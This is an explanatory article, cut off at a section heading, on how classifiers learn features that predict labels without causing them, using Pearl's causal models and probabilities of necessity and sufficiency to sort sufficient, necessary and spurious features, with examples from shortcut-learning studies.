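# Sufficient, necessary and spurious causes in learned representations

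## How a feature can predict a label without causing it

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a label to an input, such as "dog" to a photograph, "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray, or a star rating to a film review. Most classifiers today learn from a large collection of labelled examples. During training they come to rely on features, which are properties of the input such as "has pointy ears" or "has grass in the background", that tend to go with the label. Some features cause the label, meaning that changing them would change it, while others only accompany it. Both kinds can predict the label equally well on inputs that resemble the training examples, and the difference shows only when the inputs change. Researchers have used the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation to state this difference exactly. The theory also distinguishes causes by whether they are sufficient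 for the label, necessary for it, or both.

### Features, graphs and interventions

*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses a classifier of animal photographs as its running example. The model takes in a photograph as a long list of pixel values, computes a much shorter list of numbers called the *representation*, and predicts the label from those numbers. Each number is a fixed function of the pixels. It may indicate only whether two particular pixels are close to black, or it may indicate something a person would recognise, such as the presence of a dog's face. Annotators label each photograph according to what they see in it, so the photograph causes its label. For example, an annotator who sees a dog's face writes "dog". Grass doesn't influence what the annotator writes, but it still predicts the label because photographs of dogs often have grass in them.

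*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) sets out Pearl's formal version of such a story. A *structural causal model* consists of observed variables, background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a function for each observed variable that computes its value from its direct causes and some of the background variables. The *causal graph* has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second variable's function takes the first as an input. A simple graph for the dog photographs has four variables: setting, grass, dog face and label. Setting has arrows to grass and dog face, since both turn up more often in parks than in kitchens. Dog face has an arrow to label, but grass does not.

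An *intervention*, written do(F=f), replaces the function that normally sets F with the constant f and leaves every other function and the distribution of the background unchanged. P(Y=1 | F=1) is the share of examples with the feature that also have the label, whereas P(Y=1 | do(F=1)) is the share of all examples that would have the label if somebody gave every example the feature. For instance, "dog" may be a very common label among photographs with grass. But if an editor painted grass into every photograph in the collection without covering any dogs, the annotators would write "dog" exactly as often as before.

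We can also ask what label a single example would have had if one of its features had been different. This is its *counterfactual label*. If a photograph of a dog on a lawn is labelled "dog", the label would still be "dog" without the lawn, but it might well be something else without the dog's face. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) lists three steps for computing a counterfactual label: abduction (working out what the background variables must have been, given what actually happened), action (changing the feature) and prediction (running the functions again with the same background). Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which the theory uses to grade causes, are probabilities of counterfactual labels.

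An *environment* is a source or setting of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or country. A *distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of high-altitude and low-altitude stations, so the joint distribution of altitude and temperature differs between them. The expected temperature at a given altitude is nearly the same in both countries because the same physics produces it. If no such mechanism connects a feature to a label, their association can change whenever the circumstances that produced it change.

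### Four routes to a non-causal association

If a feature predicts a label across a large dataset, something must produce the match. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the principle that when two variables are statistically dependent, some variable causes both and accounts for the dependence. That variable may be the feature itself, in which case the feature causes the label, but it may also be the label or a third variable.

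A feature can predict a label because both have a *common cause*, such as the hospital where an X-ray was taken. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's pneumonia rate. The token predicted pneumonia because the hospital's staff placed it there and the hospital's intake of patients set the rate, but placing the token on another patient would not give that patient pneumonia.

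Sometimes a feature predicts the label because *the label causes the feature*. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues call prediction in this direction anticausal in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), and consider it ubiquitous in machine learning. They give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the strokes. If the label records that intention, the strokes are its effects, and adding a stroke to the finished digit does not change what the writer meant. The direction depends on how people collected the data. If an annotator instead labels the finished digit by looking at it, the image causes the label, as with the dog photographs. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) classifies common language tasks by whether the label is an annotation added after the text, and so an effect of it, or a hidden property that prompted the text,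 and so a cause of it. Some datasets, for example in machine translation, mix the two directions.

A feature may also be a *proxy* for the real cause. In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with annotated objects, dogs often appear with frisbees. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines this among other pairings. The annotator writes "dog" because of the dog, and the frisbee is in the picture because somebody was throwing it for the dog, so the frisbee is an imperfect sign that a dog is present. In graph terms, the dog is again a common cause, but here it is also the direct reason for the label.

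*Selection* can make a feature predict a label without any causal link between them, because it determines which examples enter the dataset. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a collection of film reviews that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies have that many, but only excellent horror films do. Suppose that half of all films in each genre are good. In the collection, nearly every horror film is good but only about half the romantic comedies are, so the word "horror" predicts a high score.

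Real associations often arise through several routes, and some are partly causal. In another of Veitch and colleagues' examples, a model predicts how many readers will mark a product review as helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and therefore more helpful reviews, which would make sentiment a cause. The type of product may also be a common cause, since people who buy books may be both more positive and quicker to vote. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which of these associations to call "spurious", since a film's genre may be a fair clue in one application and an improper one in another. Wang and Jordan apply the word to features, such as grass, that cannot causally determine the label, which is the sense needed to classify features by their causal role.

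### One table, three causal graphs

Each route produces a feature that predicts the label, and observational data alone cannot show which route produced it. In a standard example, the frequency of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, observational data are compatible with all three explanations.

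A small example with numbers makes the reason plain. Let F be a feature and Y a label, each either 0 or 1. Each is 1 in half of the examples, and the two agree in 85% of them. Those facts fix the whole table:

| | Y=1 | Y=0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F=1 | 42.5% | 7.5% | 50% |
| F=0 | 7.5% | 42.5% | 50% |

Among the examples with F=1, the share with Y=1 is 42.5 out of 50, so P(Y=1 | F=1) = 0.85.

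Three causal graphs can generate that table. In the first, F causes Y. A fair coin toss sets F, and Y is a copy of F with a 15% chance of being flipped. In the second, Y causes F. The coin toss sets Y, and F is a copy of Y with the same chance of being flipped. In the third, an unseen variable U causes both. The coin toss sets U, and F and Y are copies of U, each independently having about an 8.2% chance of being flipped. F and Y agree when neither copy is flipped or both are, which happens with probability 0.918² + 0.082², or about 0.85.

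Suppose we now set F to 1 in every example and leave the rest of each process unchanged. Where F causes Y, Y is still a noisy copy of F, so it equals 1 in 85% of examples. Where Y causes F, a fair coin still decides Y, so Y equals 1 in half of the examples. Where U causes both, Y is still copied from U, which is still a fair coin, so Y again equals 1 in half of the examples.

| Causal graph | Share with Y=1 among examples with F=1 | Share with Y=1 after do(F=1) | Share with Y=1 after do(F=0) |
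|---|---|---|---|
| F → Y | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Y → F | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F ← U → Y | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A classifier that predicts Y=F is right 85% of the time in all three worlds, because the examples have the same joint distribution in each. Accuracy on such data therefore can't distinguish the worlds, and neither can precision, calibration or any other score that depends only on the joint distribution of predictions and labels. With a bigger test set, we could estimate the table more precisely, but we still couldn't determine which graph is correct.

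Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not fully determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* uses this result as background.

Extra assumptions can sometimes help choose between causal graphs that fit the data equally well. Schölkopf and colleagues discuss one for real-valued variables: if the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise, then the data fit that description in only one direction, apart from certain exceptions such as a linear function with Gaussian noise. With three or more variables, patterns of conditional independence can also rule out some graphs. Neither method helps with the 85% table, because it has only two variables and stays the same when the names F and Y are swapped.

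In the three graphs above, a common cause creates the appearance of an effect where none exists. It can also make a real effect appear reversed. Park and Lee describe a clinic where each patient has a background value U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to senior patients, those with U of 0.8 or more, and treatment 1 to everybody else. A patient recovers if U is below 0.4 under treatment 0, or below 0.4 − η under treatment 1, where η is a positive number less than 0.4. Take η = 0.1. Nobody on treatment 0 recovers, since every senior is above the threshold, while 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 do. Treatment 1 looks better in the records, but 40% of patients would recover if the clinic gave everyone treatment 0, and only 30% would if it gave everyone treatment 1. The association points the wrong way even though treatment is a true cause of recovery. The clinic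 lacks *exogeneity*, the condition that observed and interventional frequencies agree, which holds in the F → Y row of the table.

### Why training settles on whatever predicts

Training a classifier usually means adjusting its parameters to minimise its average error on the training examples. That error depends only on the predictions and the labels, not on how the data arose. Suppose a real cause C agrees with the label in 80% of examples, and the label in turn produces a feature F that agrees with it in 85%. When C and F disagree, F matches the label about 59% of the time (0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17 against 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12). The rule with the fewest errors therefore always follows F and ignores C. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) makes the general point that, within a single training environment, nothing in error minimisation favours separating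 causal features from spurious ones.

Geirhos and colleagues gave the resulting behaviour its usual name, *shortcut learning*. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy demonstration, they trained a standard fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned position, and it did no better than random guessing when the positions no longer matched the categories. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

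A model can rely on a shortcut even when it has access to a perfect cause, although the calculation with C and F might suggest otherwise, since the shortcut could then offer no further reduction in error. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes an experiment in which a linear model had access to a feature that determined the label perfectly and a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model still did no better than chance on the test. This happens because standard training, after finding a way to fit the data, drifts towards the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the one that keeps training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. When the shortcut has a large numerical scale, relying on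 it increases the margin a lot, so the model classifies most examples by the shortcut and overfits to the few that the shortcut gets wrong.

How often this happens depends on the task. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023), in *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, trained small networks on synthetic data in which they could vary the difficulty of the true rule and the share of examples that broke the misleading correlation. When the true rule was a straight boundary, ordinary training found it until the correlated examples made up about 99% of the data. When the true rule was complicated, the networks relied more on the misleading variable even though the rule predicted the label perfectly, and larger networks did so less than smaller ones. When the classes overlapped, so that no rule could be perfect, larger networks relied on the misleading variable more than smaller ones, especially when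 the data contained few counterexamples. The result for the straight boundary seems to conflict with the failure of the linear model, but the linear-model experiment deliberately enlarged the scale of the shortcut, which may explain much of the difference.

Much larger models behave the same way. Gairola and colleagues tested five families of vision models in November 2026, from specialist object detectors to a multimodal language model. On COCO photographs, the models scored between 5.4 and 11.0 percentage points lower when an object appeared with unusual companions than with typical ones. More training data did not help in the comparison they could make. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million image–text pairs, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on 2 billion. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

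Gairola and colleagues tested whether unusual images are simply harder to recognize by showing artificial scenes to people and models. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of scenes where it appeared beside things that never accompany it in COCO. A version of the vision model DINOv3 with standard training scored 98.0% on the first kind of scene and 67.0% on the second. After training on images with objects pasted into unlikely combinations, the same model reached 97.0% on the unusual scenes. The objects were therefore recognizable, and the model's weakness came largely from correlations in the training set.

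Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, from closely related scenes to wholly unrelated ones. Across 35 models, accuracy was roughly 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related. A cat pasted into an unrelated scene is still a cat, so the drop measures reliance on something other than the object. When they removed the objects and kept only the backgrounds, six representative models named the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for a random choice among ImageNet's thousand classes.

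A model can find a shortcut in the wording of a question about an image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of 2025, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without supplying the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average across six benchmarks. General knowledge and lucky guesses explain part of that accuracy, but a second result is harder to explain that way. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions it beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and it beat radiologists, who had the X-rays, by more than 10% on average. The wording of a question has no effect on what is in a patient's chest, but it predicted the answers in that dataset.

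Removing shortcuts can lower a model's overall performance, because shortcuts also produce correct answers. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 kinds of misleading cue from GPT-4o's errors, such as an open umbrella that leads a model to report rain under a sunny sky. Because they picked cases where models fail, their scores do not show how common such failures are. To reduce these failures, they trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images that contained some of the cues. This raised its accuracy on unseen cues from 35.2% to 78.4% but lowered its overall performance by 14%. Yang and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the model had relied on shortcuts for some of its correct answers.

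## Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities, and the four kinds of feature

Philosophers distinguish causes that are *sufficient* for their effect, *necessary* for it, or both. A dog's face is sufficient for an annotator to write "dog", but it is not necessary, because a clear view of the dog from behind is also enough. The word "not" can make a favourable film review unfavourable, but only if the review contains something to negate, so the word is not sufficient on its own. In *Probabilities of causation* (1999), Pearl expressed necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. This suits learned features, since few of them affect the label in every example.

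### Causes as conditions

In logic, F is a sufficient condition for Y if Y holds whenever F does, and a necessary condition if Y never holds without F. Neither relation has to be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of Penelope, who remembers giving a lecture. Her memory is sufficient for the lecture having taken place, because nobody can remember an event that never happened, but the memory did not cause the lecture.

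Many ordinary causes are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, imagines experts who trace a house fire to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. It was not sufficient either, because the fire needed flammable material nearby and a sprinkler in the right place would have prevented it. The short circuit was one of a set of conditions that together were sufficient, and the others would not have started the fire without it. Mackie calls such a cause an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

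As a formula, the fire occurs exactly when "(F and X) or W" is true. F is the short circuit, X stands for the other conditions it needed, and W covers every other way for the fire to start. Mackie also allows for simpler cases in which X, W or both drop out:

- "F or W" makes F sufficient but unnecessary.
- "F and X" makes F necessary but insufficient.
- "F" alone makes it both sufficient and necessary.

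These shorter formulas correspond to the three kinds of causal feature that machine-learning researchers distinguish. Their scheme has no separate category for the full formula, which Mackie considers the standard case.

According to Mackie, a person who says that the short circuit caused this fire usually implies that F and X were present and that the alternatives in W were absent. In those circumstances, the short circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the fire. In a dataset, the circumstances differ between examples, so a feature may be necessary in some and redundant in others. We can therefore count how often it is necessary and how often it is sufficient.

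Logical conditions alone are a poor basis for the count. If the metal token that revealed the hospital on chest X-rays had appeared on every scan with pneumonia and on no others, it would have been a logically necessary and sufficient condition for pneumonia. Pearl attributes this weakness to the notation of logic, which cannot distinguish a stable mechanism from a passing association. Counterfactual labels can, because adding or removing the token would not change whether the patient has pneumonia.

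### Three probabilities of causation

Let the feature F and the label Y each be either 0 or 1. Write Y(F=1) and Y(F=0) for an example's counterfactual labels with the feature set to 1 and to 0. Pearl defines three quantities:

- The *probability of necessity* is PN = P(Y(F=0)=0 | F=1, Y=1). Among examples with both the feature and the label, it is the share that would lose the label if they lost the feature.
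- The *probability of sufficiency* is PS = P(Y(F=1)=1 | F=0, Y=0). Among examples with neither, it is the share that would gain the label if they gained the feature.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is PNS = P(Y(F=1)=1 and Y(F=0)=0). It is the share of all examples in which the label would be present with the feature and absent without it.

These definitions are still standard. Wang and Li (2025) use them unchanged in *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models*, and Wang and Jordan extend them from a single yes-or-no feature to a representation of many numbers. In their extension, "with the feature" means that the representation takes one particular value, and "without the feature" means that it takes another value drawn from the rest of the data.

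PN and PS concern different examples. A photograph that shows a dog's face and carries the label "dog" counts towards PN but not towards PS. Pearl excludes such examples from PS because PS measures a feature's capacity to produce the label, which is only possible when the label is absent to begin with.

PNS combines the two:

PNS = P(F=1, Y=1) × PN + P(F=0, Y=0) × PS

This holds because any example whose label would be present with the feature and absent without it must have either both (F=1, Y=1) or neither (F=0, Y=0). PN is the fraction of the first group made up of such examples, and PS is the corresponding fraction of the second. Multiplying each fraction by its group's proportion of all examples and adding the results gives PNS.

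The two weights add up to the share of examples in which feature and label agree, which is usually less than 1. PNS can therefore be smaller than both PN and PS. Pearl illustrates this with a bet on a fair coin. Let F=1 mean that the gambler bets on heads and Y=1 that the gambler wins. If the gambler bet on heads and won, the coin landed heads and a bet on tails would have lost, so PN = 1. If the gambler bet on tails and lost, the coin landed heads and a bet on heads would have won, so PS = 1. But PNS is only 1/2, because the coin must land heads for a bet on heads to win and a bet on tails to lose.

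Betting on heads doesn't change the chance of winning, so here a feature with perfect PN and PS has no correlation with the label. *Monotonicity*, the condition that adding the feature never removes the label from any example, excludes such cases.

The three probabilities depend only on how the label responds to the feature, not on the process connecting them. Pearl describes a lamp that either of two switches can turn on. Switch 1 also disconnects switch 2, so when both are on, most people would say that switch 1 is causing the light. But the lamp responds to both switches in the same way, so PN and PS cannot account for the difference.

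### The four kinds in one example

To compare the kinds of feature, suppose A and B are independent features, with A present in half of the examples and B in a fraction b of them. The kind of feature that A is depends on the rule that sets the label.

If Y = A, the label always follows A, so PN and PS are both 1.

If Y = A or B, adding A to an example that has neither A nor the label always produces the label, so PS = 1. Removing A from an example that has both removes the label only if B is absent, so PN = 1 − b.

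If Y = A and B, removing A from an example with the label always removes the label, so PN = 1. Adding A to an example that lacks A produces the label only if B is present, so PS = b.

Finally, let Z be a marker that copies Y correctly in 90% of examples. Changing Z has no effect on Y, so PN and PS are both 0, whichever rule sets the label.

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, build synthetic data with the same four kinds of feature: sufficient and necessary causes (SN), sufficient but unnecessary causes (SF), necessary but insufficient causes (NC) and spurious features (SP).

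| Feature and rule | Kind | PN, b=0.5 | PS, b=0.5 | PNS, b=0.5 | PN, b=0.1 | PS, b=0.1 | PNS, b=0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, when Y = A | SN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, when Y = A or B | SF | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A, when Y = A and B | NC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Z, a 90% copy of Y | SP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pearl proved two general results that explain why the 1s in the middle rows do not change. Adding an independent condition that can block the label does not change PN, because the condition did not block the label in any example that has it. Adding an alternative cause does not change PS, because that cause must have been inactive in any example without the label. Changing "Y = A" to "Y = A and B" therefore lowers only PS, and changing it to "Y = A or B" lowers only PN.

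Whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for the label doesn't determine how well it predicts the label. Under the "and" rule with b = 0.5, A matches the label in 75% of examples, while the marker Z matches it in 90%.

### Regions without natural borders

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) treats PN and PS as the axes of a plane and sorts features by region. The pure cases in the table lie at the corners or along the edges, but most real features lie inside. Mackie's standard cause is an example. Suppose Y = (A and X) or W, where A, X and W are independent and each is present half the time. A then has a PN of 1/3 and a PS of 1/2, which fits none of the four kinds well. If X is present in 90% of examples and W in only 10%, PN rises to about 0.89 and PS to 0.9, so A is close to being both necessary and sufficient.

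Any border between the kinds is therefore a choice. When b = 0.1, the "or" cause in the table counts as SN with a cut-off of 0.8 and as SF with a cut-off of 0.95. Joshi and colleagues don't set a cut-off. They describe PN as high for both negation words (estimated at 0.8) and word overlap between two sentences (estimated at 0.7). They labelled only 20 altered examples to make these estimates, so a border between 0.7 and 0.8 would separate two features that can hardly be distinguished with their data.

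A feature's position also depends on the population of examples. When b falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the PN of the "or" cause rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The rule connecting A to the label hasn't changed, but A becomes nearly necessary because the alternative is rare.

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives the example of a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. Both are strictly necessary, and the rule treats them alike. But the match is sufficient whenever oxygen is present, which is nearly always, while oxygen is sufficient only when somebody strikes a match, which is rare. The match is therefore close to an SN cause and the oxygen is an NC cause, which fits the common habit of blaming the match. In a sealed chamber with constant sparks and hardly any oxygen, the roles would be reversed.

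In that paper, Pearl reports a PS of 1/3 for a version in which the match and the oxygen are each present half the time. His calculation conditions only on the absence of fire, so it gives what the 1999 paper calls the *probability of enablement*. The definition of PS also requires the match to be absent, which gives 1/2, as in the table above.

Mackie similarly argues that the answer to "What causes influenza?" depends on the population. In the general population, the virus explains why some people fall ill and others don't, but among people already exposed to it, something else must explain the difference. Mackie calls the population assumed in a causal question its *causal field*.

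Correlation between causes can move a feature from one corner of the plane to another. Suppose that B, instead of being independent of A, always equals A. Each of the four rules below then gives a label that matches A in every example:

| Rule, when B always equals A | A matches Y | PN of A | PS of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = A | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Y = A or B | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Y = A and B | 100% | 1 | 0 |
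| Y = B | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Under the "or" rule, B is present whenever A is, so removing A alone never removes the label. Pearl gives an example in which a captain signals two perfectly accurate riflemen to shoot a prisoner. Either shot would be sufficient to kill him, but neither is necessary, because the other rifleman also fires. Under the "and" rule, an example without A also lacks B, so adding A alone never produces the label. The same would be true of the fire if people struck matches wherever there was oxygen and nowhere else. A struck match would then predict fire perfectly, but striking a match where there was no fire would not start one, because there would be no oxygen.

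A genuine cause can also have a PN and PS of 0, as a spurious feature does. Suppose an example has the label when at least two of three features are present, and the three always occur together. Removing any one feature doesn't change the label, and neither does adding one where all three are absent. Each feature therefore has a PN and PS of 0, but it would decide the label in an example where exactly one of the other two was present. Here, the zeros mean that changing one feature alone would not change the label in this population, which is a weaker claim than saying that the feature has no causal role. A feature that only prevents the label can also have a PN and PS of 0. To see its effect, we have to measure how far its absence causes the label.

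No population can contain both a strictly sufficient cause S and a strictly necessary cause N that can be set independently. S gives the label to every example that has it, whatever else is true of the example, and no example without N has the label. The intervention do(S=1, N=0) would therefore require the label to be both present and absent.

The conflict disappears if adding S also adds N, as adding a real dog to a scene also adds an animal. Otherwise, a dataset can contain both kinds of cause only if one of them is less than strict. Let S, N and A be independent features that are each present half the time. If Y = S or (A and N), S keeps its PS of 1 but the PN of N falls to 1/3. If Y = N and (A or S), N keeps its PN of 1 but the PS of S falls to 1/3.

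### Competing uses of "spurious"

Researchers disagree about which parts of the plane to call "spurious". In statistics and most sciences, according to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. This definition covers only the SP corner and excludes weak causes.

Some machine-learning definitions add a condition about prediction. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious correlation as an association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. Such an attribute does predict the label in the training data, so the definition works only if "non-predictive" means that the attribute fails to predict the label elsewhere. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduces a set of test images, considers features that often accompany a class but neither cause it nor are caused by it. It calls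 such a feature spurious if the classifier treats it as part of the class, and harmful if the feature alone is sufficient for the classifier to predict that class. Sufficiency here concerns the model's prediction, whereas PS concerns the true label, so grass can be fully sufficient for a bad classifier to predict "dog" while having a PS of 0 for the label.

Wang and Jordan define the non-spuriousness of a representation as its probability of sufficiency (PS), which is high for a dog's face and 0 for grass. They treat the probability of necessity (PN) as a separate virtue, which they call efficiency. Their example of an inefficient feature is "has a dog's face and four legs". If one leg is removed from the picture, the feature is no longer present, but an annotator would still write "dog". The feature is therefore unnecessary, but it is non-spurious in their sense because it is sufficient.

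Joshi and colleagues adopt this idea and define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, averaged over the contexts in which the feature occurs. This makes any feature with a PS below 1 spurious. They admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can change the effect of almost any word, and suggest treating features with a high PS as non-spurious in practice. They then divide spurious features into irrelevant ones and necessary ones. A director's name in a film review is irrelevant because replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the verdict. The word "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary for the sentence to contradict an earlier one about growth, so even an ideal reader has to use it, but it isn't sufficient for a contradiction in general.

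This division is useful, but calling both groups spurious can make a real cause look irrelevant. One of Pearl's examples concerns leukemia deaths among children in southern Utah after nuclear tests in Nevada. If exposure was exogenous and never protected anyone, high exposure had a PS of about 0.00016 and a PN of about 0.375. Measured as 1 − PS, its spuriousness would be more than 0.9998, almost the same as that of an irrelevant marker. Yet on the same assumptions, more than a third of the exposed children who died of leukemia would have survived without the high exposure.

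It is also unclear whether negation has a low PS. Joshi and colleagues estimated PN for their features but judged PS from general knowledge of language. If a sentence follows from another, adding "not" to it usually produces a contradiction, which suggests that the PS of "not" is well above zero.

The difficulty is clearer in their own synthetic task. Each example is a sequence of ten symbols, and the label is 1 if the first two symbols match or the symbol 2 is present, but not if both are true. Joshi and colleagues call the presence of 2 a spurious feature with a high PN. But an example with label 0 and no 2 must start with two different symbols, so adding a 2 later in the sequence always changes the label to 1. The feature therefore has a PS of 1 as well as a PN of 1, and its spuriousness, defined as 1 − PS, is 0. In balanced data, the presence of a 2 on its own gives no information about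 the label, and this seems to be the property that Joshi and colleagues had in mind. But a feature can be insufficient for *predicting* the label and still be perfectly sufficient for *producing* it, as in the bet on a coin, which has the same structure.

Other researchers classify spurious features differently. Joshi and colleagues report that in 2021 Matt Gardner and colleagues counted any individual word that correlates with the label as spurious, because no word should decide the label by itself. Yang and colleagues separate spurious features from causal ones, which they divide into sufficient and necessary (SN), sufficient but unnecessary (SF), and necessary but insufficient (NC). Under this scheme, an NC feature such as "not" is a cause.

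| Source of the usage | Marker with no effect | Necessary but insufficient cause | Sufficient but unnecessary cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Spurious | Not spurious | Not spurious |
| *Spawrious* | Spurious if the classifier uses it | Not spurious | Not spurious |
| Wang and Jordan | Spurious | Spurious to the extent that PS is low | Not spurious |
| Joshi and colleagues | Spurious | Spurious, but needed | Not spurious |
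| Gardner and colleagues | Spurious | Spurious | Spurious |
| Yang and colleagues | Spurious | Cause | Cause |

The narrow usage is more practical. A model should ignore the director's name but use the word "not", so a term that covers both is no help in deciding whether to use a feature. SP therefore stands for features that have no effect on the label.

### Cat feet, pointy ears and short mouths

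Yang and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of cause with pictures of cats. They argue that cat feet are sufficient but unnecessary, because feet identify a cat but some pictures of cats don't show them. Pointy ears are necessary but insufficient, because all cats have them, but so do foxes. A short mouth is both sufficient and necessary for telling cats from foxes.

All three explanations concern what one fact lets us infer about another. Yang's slides, *Essential Causal Representation learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, describe a sufficient cause as one whose presence tells us that the result will happen, and a necessary cause as one that must have happened if the result did. Penelope's memory is sufficient for the lecture in the same sense. However, Yang and colleagues use Pearl's formal definition, which concerns what would happen to the label if somebody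 changed the feature. We can apply it by imagining that an editor alters the photographs and an annotator relabels them.

| Feature | Kind according to Yang and colleagues | Remove it from a cat (PN) | Add it where there is no cat (PS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat feet | SF | Low: the rest of the cat is usually visible | High in an empty room, low on a fox |
| Pointy ears | NC | Low: a cat with folded ears is still a cat | Low: a dog with pointed ears is still a dog |
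| Short mouth | SN | Perhaps high, if the only other choice is "fox" | Perhaps high, if the only other choice is "fox" |

Pointy ears do worst in this test. They are not necessary even for inference, because some cats have folded ears, as in the Scottish Fold breed. Even if every cat in a dataset had pointy ears, an annotator who saw one with its ears edited round would probably still write "cat" because of its eyes, whiskers and fur. Ears without points predict "not a cat" because the animals that have them usually lack the other features of a cat too. Pointy ears are therefore mainly a proxy for the whole animal, and they lie near the spurious corner by the counterfactual definition. Exogeneity fails because the ears and the other features that determine the label come from the same animal.

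The short mouth does better, but only within a narrow causal field. If an annotator must choose between "cat" and "fox", lengthening a cat's muzzle might be enough to change the answer in some photographs, and shortening a fox's muzzle might be enough in others. Once the collection includes pugs, a short mouth is no longer sufficient even for a good guess that the animal is a cat.

The PS of cat feet depends on the photograph and on how the feet are added. If two paws stick out from under a curtain in an otherwise empty room, most annotators would write "cat", so the PS is high. If the same paws are pasted onto a fox, annotators would probably still write "fox", so the PS is low. If adding cat feet means adding the whole cat, the PS is 1 in every photograph, but the edit changes far more than the feet.

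## What it means to intervene on a learned feature

The PS of cat feet depends on how an editor adds them, and every learned feature raises the same problem. In an ordinary causal model, we can set one variable and leave its causes alone. But a model computes each learned feature from the input, so we have to change the input to change the feature, and many different inputs would give the feature the value we want. To ask what label a photograph would have had without a dog's face, we first have to decide which photograph without a dog's face to replace it with.

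### Features are part of the input

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) argues that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than cause them. One thing can cause another only if we can change them independently, at least to some extent, and nobody can change a feature without changing pixels. Similarly, x and 2x cannot be separate variables in a causal graph.

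Wang and Jordan therefore leave the representation out of their causal graph, which contains only the following:

- The *design* C is whatever makes the pixels of a photograph vary together, such as a smooth style or a park setting. Nobody observes it directly.
- The input X is the list of pixel values. C has an arrow to every pixel.
- The label Y is what the annotator writes. Every pixel has an arrow to Y, but C does not, because the annotator sees only the photograph.

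The representation f(X) is not a separate node in the graph because it is a fixed function of the pixels, with no randomness that could make it vary separately from them. Wang and Jordan still treat it as a potential cause of the label because the pixels cause the label.

In this graph, the photograph as a whole and its label have no common cause. But C can be a common cause of two features, as a park setting is of grass and dogs.

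### Averaging over the possible edits

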